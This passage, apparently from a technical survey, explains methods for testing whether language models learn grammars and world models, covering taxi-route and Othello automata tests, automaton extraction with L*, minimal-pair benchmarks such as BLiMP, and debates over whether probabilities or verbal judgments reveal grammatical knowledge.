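In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a street map of Manhattan as the automaton, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training string contained a starting point, a destination, a series of compass directions and an end symbol. A state consisted of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after street lengths were altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

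The models seemed to have learned the map. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model really were the shortest. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could usually read off the taxi's position. The new measures gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Top next symbol legal | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
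|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when Vafa and colleagues compared only single next symbols, so its failures appeared only in longer continuations. They also drew a map from the model's routes, and it had streets that ran in impossible directions. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

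To test whether this mattered in practice, they replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns that still left a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns at random reduced the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were legal from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced legal routes 74% of the time when 75% of its turns were random detours, and 51% of the time when each detour was the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. Random walks visit more varied situations than shortest paths do, but this model also had about 30 times as many training routes and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path model, so the kind of route may not be the only reason it did better.

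The board game Othello gave a similar result. A model trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 and 1.00. Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56.

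### Results for newer models

Longer training improves the taxi results but does not solve the problem. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. They compared ordinary next-symbol training with three alternatives, including their own method, NextLat. NextLat trains the network to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next symbol, which encourages it to summarise the past compactly.

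| Training method | Legal new routes | Compression | Legal routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next symbol only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future symbols | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several future symbols, predicted jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

All four models scored 100% on legal next symbols. NextLat did best overall, but compression scores poorly predicted how well the models handled detours. Joint prediction scored half as high on compression as ordinary training but did no worse on detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several future symbols improves compression on taxi routes, so the effect may depend on details of the training.

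Most tests of recent commercial models have the model work out the states in writing, which is a different skill from tracking them in next-symbol probabilities. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026) had four leading models simulate 116 random machines step by step. Some runs were correct through 128 steps, but accuracy dropped sharply after 20 steps. On *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about changing states, Grok 4.6 at its high reasoning setting scored 100 on the easy problems and 76.8 on the hard ones, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75.8 and 46.5.

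### Extracting an automaton from a network

An experimenter can also build an automaton from the model's behaviour and compare it with the grammar's, instead of testing selected pairs of prefixes. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for recurrent networks trained as recognisers, using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns from a teacher that can classify any string. The teacher must also check any automaton that L* proposes and, if it is wrong, return a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

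L* keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. Each cell records whether the teacher accepts the prefix followed by the continuation. If two rows are identical, L* treats their prefixes as leading to the same state. For example, if the only column is the empty continuation, 6 5 8 7 and 8 7 have identical rows because neither is a complete string. A column for 3 1 separates them, because 6 5 8 7 3 1 is grammatical and 8 7 3 1 is not. L* uses each counterexample to find a column that separates two prefixes it had wrongly merged.

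Each state in the automaton that L* extracts reflects a difference in how the teacher, here the network, classifies strings. If this automaton has more states than the smallest automaton for the grammar, the network must misclassify some strings.

A network can classify any given string, but there are infinitely many strings, so a proposed automaton cannot be checked against the network on all of them. Weiss and colleagues approximated this check by dividing the network's internal states into regions and using the regions as the states of a second automaton. When the two automata disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the network's classification differed from the proposed automaton's, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise, they divided the regions more finely and continued. Agreement between the automata does not prove that the network matches them.

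For each network trained on one of the seven Tomita grammars, this method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. It was also much better than random sampling at finding errors. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method soon found that it accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds.

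### Extraction from language models

A language model needs a rule for accepting strings before L* can use it as a teacher. In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) used Hewitt and colleagues' threshold on each next-symbol probability as this rule.

Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, also made use of the next-symbol sets. Their algorithm samples strings from the model and records which symbols the model allows after each prefix. It then looks for a prefix where the proposed automaton allows a different set, and turns the disagreement into a counterexample in one of two ways:

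- If the automaton allows a symbol that the model forbids, the algorithm follows the automaton to a complete string. Suppose that the automaton allows a 6 after 6 5 8 7 3 1 and the model does not. The automaton then accepts 6 5 8 7 3 1 6 5, but the model rejects it.
- If the model allows a symbol that the automaton forbids, the model generates the rest of the string. The model accepts the result, but the automaton rejects it.

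Next-symbol sets supply information that grammatical strings alone do not, because a symbol missing from the set rules out every string that would continue the prefix with it. For example, strings of 1s fit both the language of all strings of 1s and the language of all strings of 0s and 1s, but next-symbol sets that never include 0 rule out the second language. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that any two different minimal automata differ in the next-symbol set or completeness of some prefix of a grammatical string. Gold's negative result about learning from grammatical strings alone does not apply to a learner that has this extra information.

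They tested the algorithm on transformers trained on 11 regular languages: six of the Tomita grammars, Parity, and four languages of nested brackets with limited depth. These are the average numbers of states they extracted from some of the models over ten runs:

| Language | States in the grammar's automaton | From 10 samples | From 100 samples | From 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 repeated | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
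| Even numbers of 0s and 1s | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 bracket types, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 bracket types, depth 4 | 32 | 21.0 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 bracket types, depth 3 | 41 | 32.5 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 bracket types, depth 3 | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86 |
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18.3 |

The matches are close partly because Bhattamishra and colleagues retrained the models until they were more accurate. Extraction from the less thoroughly trained models had given 28 states for the four-state language and 189 for the eight-state one. The researchers kept an imperfect Parity model to show what extraction reveals.

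They also prompted two Meta language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using a description of a language and some examples. The larger model learned the language of repeated 10 perfectly, but for Parity it learned a regular pattern other than Parity. The automaton extracted from it had 39 states instead of 2. That automaton predicted every next-symbol set correctly for 98.1% of the model's new strings, while the true Parity automaton did so for only 2.7%.

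### What a counterexample adds to random testing

All 1,000 strings that Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled from their imperfect Parity model were valid, which shows only that its error rate is probably below 0.3%. In one run, the algorithm extracted a 26-state automaton from these samples in 10 seconds. Listing 1,000 strings on which this automaton disagreed with Parity took another 16 seconds, and the model was wrong about 987 of them. Many of the errors involved long runs of 0s.

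A counterexample search can find rare errors that random sampling would probably miss. It can also find grammatical strings that the model rejects, which never appear among the model's samples. The 987 errors do not mean that the model is usually wrong, because the search targeted strings on which the model was likely to fail. The search can also miss errors. With only 100 samples, it found none in the Parity model, because none of the next-symbol sets in those samples revealed the problem.

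*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also looks for rare failures, using sequences of legal moves chosen to lead a model to make an illegal move.

### Thresholds and large automata

All these tests turn probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, and the result can depend heavily on the cut-off. In a compression test with ε at 0.01, a symbol with probability 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other counts as a failure, although the two probabilities are almost the same. Bhattamishra and colleagues used a cut-off called top-p, which allows the most likely symbols until their total probability reaches p. The automaton they extracted from the smaller Meta model for repeated 10 differed from the true language on only two strings with p at 0.9, but on more than 500 with p at 0.95.

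Another method compares the probabilities themselves. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) extract an automaton with probabilities on its transitions and merge prefixes whose next-symbol probabilities are close enough. The experimenter must still decide how close they have to be.

The tests also need an automaton of manageable size. Vafa and colleagues' measures require the language's true automaton, which nobody has for English. Extraction does not, but finding the model's errors requires a way to check whether a string belongs to the language. Brackets with unlimited nesting have no finite automaton, because each additional open bracket creates a new equivalence class. Even for a regular language, an imperfect model may need a huge automaton. When Bhattamishra and colleagues prompted the larger Meta model with a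 language of two bracket types, fewer than 30% of the model's strings were valid, and the extraction algorithm had found over 1,000 states without reaching a consistent automaton. A large vocabulary also slows extraction, because the algorithm has to try every token from every state.

### Behaviour and internal computation

A model that passes these tests behaves as if it tracked the grammar's states, but it may work in some other way, such as by using a lookup table. The tests also cannot show how a model groups symbols, because the earlier alternative grammar with D and E has the same equivalence classes as the original.

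A model that fails these tests may still have the states. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model and found an accurate map of Manhattan. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activity to move the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to its destination. For 94% of intersections, the model then chose the correct final turn in more than half of the trials, so it was using the map to choose its moves.

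Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of prefixes from the compression test. In every pair, including 94 that failed the test, the model's internal activity after both prefixes indicated the correct intersection. The errors arose later in the continuations. The model's representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and on long rides far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakens and other intersections interfere with it. Moving the destination further away lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the model still located the taxi correctly after both prefixes in 99.8% of cases. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after each move, the score on the original test rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

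Vafa and colleagues were right that the model's routes do not follow a consistent map. This was mostly because the model lost its place on long rides, but tests of behaviour alone could not distinguish that from having learned the wrong map.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies compression and distinction to a network's neurons. For two prefixes that lead to the same state, compression is the number of neurons active after both, divided by the number active after at least one. For prefixes that lead to different states, distinction is 1 minus this ratio. High scores show that the neurons' activity reflects the automaton's states, but showing that the network uses this activity would still require changing it, as Beckmann and colleagues did.

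## Applying the two tests to natural language

Natural language has no membership check, so the experimenter has to rely on speakers' judgments, and speakers sometimes disagree. People also express some meanings far more often than others, so a model trained on what they write gives each sentence a probability that reflects its meaning as well as its grammar.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sentences about keys. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical because the singular "key" needs "is", but such slips are common, and the sentence is short and ordinary. A grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole is much less likely to appear, so a model that predicts English well may give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability.

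In 1957 Noam Chomsky contrasted the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. English speakers hear the sentence as grammatical, though it is nonsense, but they reject the reversal. Chomsky argued that a statistical model would treat both strings as equally remote from English. *Grammaticality and Language Modelling* (Niu and Penn, 2020) describes the best-known reply, a statistical model that Fernando Pereira built in 2000. It gave the sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal. Both strings contain the same words, so the rarity of the words cannot explain the difference. Minimal pairs apply the same kind of control to individual rules of grammar.

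### Minimal pairs

One of Niu and Penn's examples is:

- The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself.
- The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed themselves. (ungrammatical)

As with pairs of artificial strings, a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and guessing scores 50%. Substituting "themselves" changes one word, like the change in a one-edit foil.

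The difference is how the experimenter chooses the edit. A random edit may break any rule, several rules or none. Here a linguist picked "themselves" to test one rule, that a reflexive pronoun refers to something in its own clause. The sentence includes "the bankers" to mislead a model that only looks for an earlier plural noun. If a model fails many such pairs, the experimenter knows which rule to suspect. But the test covers only the rules its designers thought to include.

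Random edits are also harder to use in English. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences and either inserted one to five random tokens, deleted one to five, or shuffled five neighbouring ones. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model classified about 94% of the edited sentences as ungrammatical. By that estimate, about one foil in 16 was still grammatical. With an artificial language, the membership check would have removed such foils.

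A carefully chosen edit can still introduce bias. "Himself" and "themselves" are not equally common, so a model may assign one a higher probability whatever the rule requires. Niu and Penn describe a design from 2020 that keeps the pronoun fixed and changes the nouns. It compares the probability of "herself" after "The girl said that the mother saw" with its probability after "The girl said that the mothers saw". Length can also bias the comparison, so *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses only pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens.

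In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation on the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Someya, Yoshida and Oseki (2024) showed that the linguist's method also works on artificial languages. One of their languages imitates sentences such as "The dogs that the cat chases bark", where the first noun goes with the last verb. They made each foil by swapping two nouns or two verbs, which kept the number of each right but broke the matching. They trained small language models on 90,000 strings. When each type of noun or verb had five different words, their transformer passed 84% of the pairs at familiar lengths and 57% at greater lengths. With 100 words for each type, it passed 51%, which is close to guessing. So a model may partly learn a rule with a small vocabulary and miss it with a larger one. But these transformers had only about a million parameters, and models of English train on vastly more text.

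### Scores on BLiMP and its successors

*BLiMP* has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 broader categories. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the sentences come from templates and a word list, and that *BLiMP* includes only material on which human judges largely agree. This agreement replaces the membership check, but it is never complete. For *BLiMP-RO*, the Romanian set, native speakers' judgements matched the intended ones 96% of the time on the 493 pairs that remained after validation. A model that scored 98% on those pairs would not necessarily know Romanian better than the speakers do.

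In tests that Hu and colleagues published in 2026, models passed about 80% of English pairs. The tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Llama-3-70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters. Scores for the strongest commercial models are scarce because the test needs a model's probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023) point out in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that companies often limit access to these probabilities.

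For subject-verb agreement, small models are often enough. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) tests agreement in 101 languages with more than 128,000 automatically built pairs. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that the Goldfish models, with only 125 million parameters, average 95.8% on its European languages. Other constructions are harder. *BLiMPPI* tests polarity items, words such as "ever" that usually need a negative or a question. For example, "Nobody has ever left" is grammatical but "Somebody has ever left" is not. These are some of its results, in per cent:

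| Language | Polarity pairs | Goldfish | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B | Six models, polarity | Six models, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 1,771 | 86.6 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 87.9 | 96.3 |
| Slovak | 294 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 84.4 | 80.7 | 90.3 |
| Greek | 87 | 93.1 | 96.6 | 92.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 |
| Icelandic | 47 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 85.1 | 66.7 | 86.4 |

Model size matters less than one might expect. In Slovak, the tiny Goldfish model beat Llama 70B by 12 points, perhaps because each Goldfish model is trained on a single language.

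Some scores are far below the 50% or so expected of a model that knows nothing about the rule. EuroLLM, a model with 9 billion parameters, passed only 6.4% of the Icelandic polarity pairs, and *Copy First, Translate Later* mentions Japanese constructions on which models scored as low as 17%. When a model nearly always favours the ungrammatical sentence, something else about that sentence, such as its length, words or meaning, must be raising its probability.

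### Splitting a probability into message and grammar

Hu and colleagues worked out how meaning and grammar combine in a sentence's probability. Suppose that a writer has a message m in mind, with probability P(m), and puts it into words. The result is grammatical (g = 1) or contains an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σ P(m) × P(g | m) × P(s | m, g), summed over all messages m and both values of g

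To simplify this, they assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, that errors are rare and about equally likely for every message, and that an error usually produces something close to the correct wording. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors that could occur at one point. For a grammatical string,

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

If s′ is a string with one error, and only the same message is likely to have produced it, then

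P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. P(m) cancels, so the grammatical string is more probable however strange the message is. If the two strings express different messages, P(m) no longer cancels, and a common message with an error can be more probable than a rare message without one.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that can be made from "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical:

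- The moon emerges.
- A moon emerges.
- The moons emerge.

GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because Earth has one moon and people write about a single moon much more often than about several.

Those two strings differ by a single letter, so a one-edit test would count this as a failure. But "The moon emerge" is also one edit from "The moon emerges", which is more likely what was meant. Hu and colleagues list both pairs among the seven minimal pairs in their example. But by their definition, the ungrammatical string in a pair should almost certainly express the same message as the grammatical one, and "The moon emerge" cannot do this for both grammatical strings. An edit distance of one is therefore not enough to make a pair fair in English.

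### How pairs can succeed when pooling fails

A model can do well within pairs and badly on the pooled sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 1% and K is 10. An error then makes a string 1,000 times less probable, which adds about 10 bits to its loss. Suppose also that the log probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 bits, which is plausible when some sentences are short and ordinary and others are long and odd.

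If the messages within each pair match exactly, the model passes every pair. If we instead compare a random grammatical sentence with a random ungrammatical one, the difference in log probability between their messages has a standard deviation of 28 bits. This difference often outweighs the 10-bit penalty for the error, so the pooled AUC is only 0.64.

This model also samples grammatical sentences 99% of the time. Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that models almost always produce grammatical text even though the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap so much. The two are compatible in this example because a sample is likely to be grammatical if ungrammatical strings have little total probability, whereas the AUC compares the probabilities of individual strings.

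Real models pass only about 80% of pairs. The messages in real pairs never match perfectly, and if they differed with a standard deviation of 12 bits, the model above would also pass 80%. But a model that had learned only some of the rules could get the same score. We cannot tell from the theory which explanation is right for a particular model.

### The three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English and two other models for Chinese.

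Hu and colleagues first predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message, and that this correlation would be weaker when the messages were less alike. They estimated how alike the messages were using a separate network that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. Both parts of the prediction largely held. This is good evidence against the idea that a model gives all ungrammatical strings the same tiny probability, but weak evidence that the model has learned grammar, because the sentences in a pair share most of their words, and even a model based only on word frequencies would give them correlated probabilities.

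Hu and colleagues' second prediction was that the model's probabilities for a pair of sentences would differ more when people rated one sentence much higher than the other. The ratings came from earlier studies, in which people rated sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale. The prediction held in both languages. The correlation weakened in English as the messages became less alike, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese, which had only 213 pairs before filtering.

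Finally, they predicted that probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were pooled. They tried five scores: total log probability, the average per token, SLOR, and two that compare the model with a simpler source of random words. No pooled AUC was above 0.75. The per-token average and SLOR did best, which suggests that differences in length caused some of the overlap. A model that had learned no grammar would also separate the sentences poorly, so this result fits the theory but doesn't show that the models know any rules. The evidence that they do comes from the pairs and from the match with human ratings.

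### Whether a usable threshold should exist

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, reject the comparison within pairs. An English speaker can judge a single sentence without seeing a corrected version beside it, so a model that can only judge sentences in pairs already differs from people. If probability reveals a model's knowledge of grammar, they argue, a probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They looked for the best threshold for each of 13 models on two sets of sentences, one of them *BLiMP*, but these thresholds classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly.

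Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts this failure. In the numerical example above, the best threshold would correctly classify about 60% of an equal mix of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, even though the model passes every matched pair. No threshold on total probability can work for an infinite language. A low score on a threshold test therefore does not show that a model lacks the rules.

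But without an independent way to check that the messages match, defenders of a model can use this reply to blame any failed pair on its messages. Hu and colleagues argue that studies with loosely matched pairs may underestimate models, and cite Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' study as an example. Hu and colleagues' measure of similarity is only approximate, so it can't show whether a particular failure comes from the message or from the grammar.

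Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested the role of meaning directly. They wrote 50 sets of sentences like these:

| Ending of "John was craving a glass of ..." | Kind of sentence |
|---|---|
| cold water | ordinary |
| cold beer | grammatical, less frequent phrase |
| water cold | ungrammatical |
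| cold tears | grammatical, odd thing to want |
| cold laptops | grammatical, cannot be drunk |

In all eight models, sentences like the one about laptops increased the loss more than the ungrammatical ones did. Sentences like the one about tears increased it about as much as the ungrammatical ones did in seven models, and more in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare inferring bad grammar from a low probability to seeing a diner's look of disgust and concluding that the food has too much salt, when it could have too much oregano.

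Their experiment shows that a high loss alone is not a sign of bad grammar. Hu and colleagues would expect this, because a craving for cold laptops is a very improbable message. Every model still had a higher loss on the ungrammatical sentences than on the less frequent grammatical ones, so the results do not show that models are insensitive to grammar. All the ungrammatical sentences had a noun and adjective in the wrong order, and other violations might increase the loss by more or less.

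The linguist Roni Katzir objected in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. A speaker can recognise "The key to the cabinets are on the table" as both a likely thing to hear and a mistake. A model outputs a single probability, which mixes likelihood with grammaticality. Hu and colleagues accept that the two notions are distinct, but argue that well-matched pairs of sentences can still reveal what a model has learned about grammar.

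Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the internal activity of six models to tell ordinary sentences from randomly edited versions of them. On three English test sets, the probe separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than probability did. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical. The probe's scores correlated only weakly or moderately with the log probabilities, with correlations ranging from 0.09 to 0.47.

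The probe needs no comparison sentence, so it comes closer to what Leivada and colleagues ask for. It was trained on English but also worked on other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, it raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.83 in Swedish and from 0.47 to 0.65 in Russian, though these scores are still well short of a speaker's judgement. On Dutch minimal pairs, the same model's probabilities did slightly better than the probe, at 86% against 84%. The probe's results are evidence against Katzir's "entirely foreign" claim, but they do not show that the models use the information the probe detects when they generate text.

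### Asking the model in words

An experimenter can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. This requires no access to probabilities, and the model judges a single sentence, as a human participant would. But the model must be able to interpret the question, including the word "grammatical". A model whose training text never included that word might follow every rule of English and still be unable to answer.

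*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) tested whether two versions of GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT could judge if a sentence was grammatical. The test had 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight constructions. Each model judged each sentence ten times, which gave 2,400 answers. The models were right 57% of the time and answered yes 75% of the time. None of them did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Their answers were also unstable, and on average nearly two of a model's ten answers about a sentence differed from its more common answer.

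Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalysed the same material. They wrote a matching sentence for each of the 80 and compared the models' probabilities for each pair. The two GPT-3 models scored perfectly or nearly so on every construction except centre embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another. People also did badly on centre embedding, at 47% accuracy. The differences in the models' loss also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67.

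The 2024 reply also questioned the answer key. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as ungrammatical. Some people may also accept "themselves" as a singular pronoun. A membership check would settle such cases in an artificial language, but in English a participant who disagrees with the key may be making a mistake or may speak a different variety.

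The wording of the question also affected the results. Dentella and colleagues had let the models answer freely, while people had to press one of two keys. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the preference for answering yes disappeared in all but one model. The GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people.

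Leivada, Dentella and Günther replied that this scoring was too generous. One model had answered "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and the reanalysis counted the final C as the answer "correct". They also pointed out that the sentences had been online before the second test, so the newer models might have seen them. These objections weaken the claim that GPT-4 judges grammar better than people, but Leivada and colleagues accept that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than the older models.

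Hu and Levy had already compared the two methods more broadly. They found that models' answers in words were generally worse than their probabilities, and that the two agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. They concluded that a wrong answer in words is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule. A right answer may also come from grammar books in the training text rather than from the knowledge that guides the model's writing.

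Newer models do better. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) asked models to choose the better sentence in each of 150 pairs from a linguistics journal. The choices came close to human judgements. They were closer for word forms and agreement than for constructions that depend more on meaning, and changing the prompt made little difference. A forced choice removes the bias towards answering yes, but it again relies on a comparison sentence, which Leivada and colleagues object to.

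Chesi, Vespignani and Zamparelli (2026), in *Large Language Models Under Evaluation*, found that GPT-4 captured some subtle restrictions on Italian pronouns that a child arguably could not learn from grammatical examples alone. However, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, concluded that larger models "still do not comprehend language on a par with humans".

A model's reasoning about the question can also cause errors. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models often begin by paraphrasing or translating the sentence, which can hide the feature they need to judge. For example, a paraphrase of "The key to the cabinets are on the table" may correct "are" to "is".

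### Judging the sentences a model writes

In a generative test on natural language, the experimenter has the model write text and then checks whether each sentence is grammatical. Human judges are slow, but an automatic parser can replace them only if it rejects ungrammatical sentences, and the two parsers that Okanohara and Tsujii tried did not.

*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) uses a more precise tool, the English Resource Grammar, which covers more ordinary text than any other formal grammar that runs on a computer. The study uses it to assign each sentence a complete structure, then compares the structures in news text written by language models and by people. The grammar sorts words and constructions into a detailed hierarchy of types, so the comparison can show which types the models use more or less often than people do. This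 resembles checking how often a model uses each rule of an artificial grammar, except that the baseline is human writing instead of known rule probabilities.

Such a grammar can still misjudge whether a sentence belongs to the language. It may reject a correct sentence because it lacks a word or a rule, or accept a sentence by giving it a structure the writer never intended. Testing human text with the same software helps to correct for these errors. If the grammar rejects 8% of a newspaper's sentences and 8% of a model's, there is no reason from this test to think that the model makes more mistakes. If it rejects 15% of the model's, someone should read the rejected sentences before calling them ungrammatical.

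Even perfect output leaves much of the grammar untested, because a writer can avoid difficult constructions. For example, "The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack" has three subjects but only two verbs. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) gives it as the one example in a comparison of grammaticality judgements on which people matched the intended answer better than models did. Few people write sentences with this structure, with or without the missing verb. If the structure occurred once in 100,000 sentences, a sample of 10,000 would contain no example nine times out of ten. A model could get it wrong every time and still appear to write flawless English. *BLiMP*, by contrast, has 1,000 pairs for every construction it covers, however rare the construction is in ordinary text.

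Asking the model to complete a sentence gives the experimenter more control. After "The key to the cabinets", the next verb should be singular. But the model may continue with "in the kitchen" or choose a verb like "fell", which has the same form in the singular and the plural. The experimenter must exclude such completions or write a beginning that allows fewer continuations.

When the sentences in a minimal pair differ only in their last word, completion and minimal pairs use almost the same information. In the example with the pilot, everything before the pronoun is identical, so the ratio between the probabilities of "himself" and "themselves" is also the ratio between the probabilities of the two sentences, ignoring the end symbol. A model that gives "himself" 0.51 and "themselves" 0.49 passes the pair, but nearly half of its completions are ungrammatical. If the probabilities are 0.98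 and 0.02, the score on the pair is the same, but only one completion in 50 is wrong. Experimenters who report accuracy on pairs should therefore also report the size of the difference in loss.
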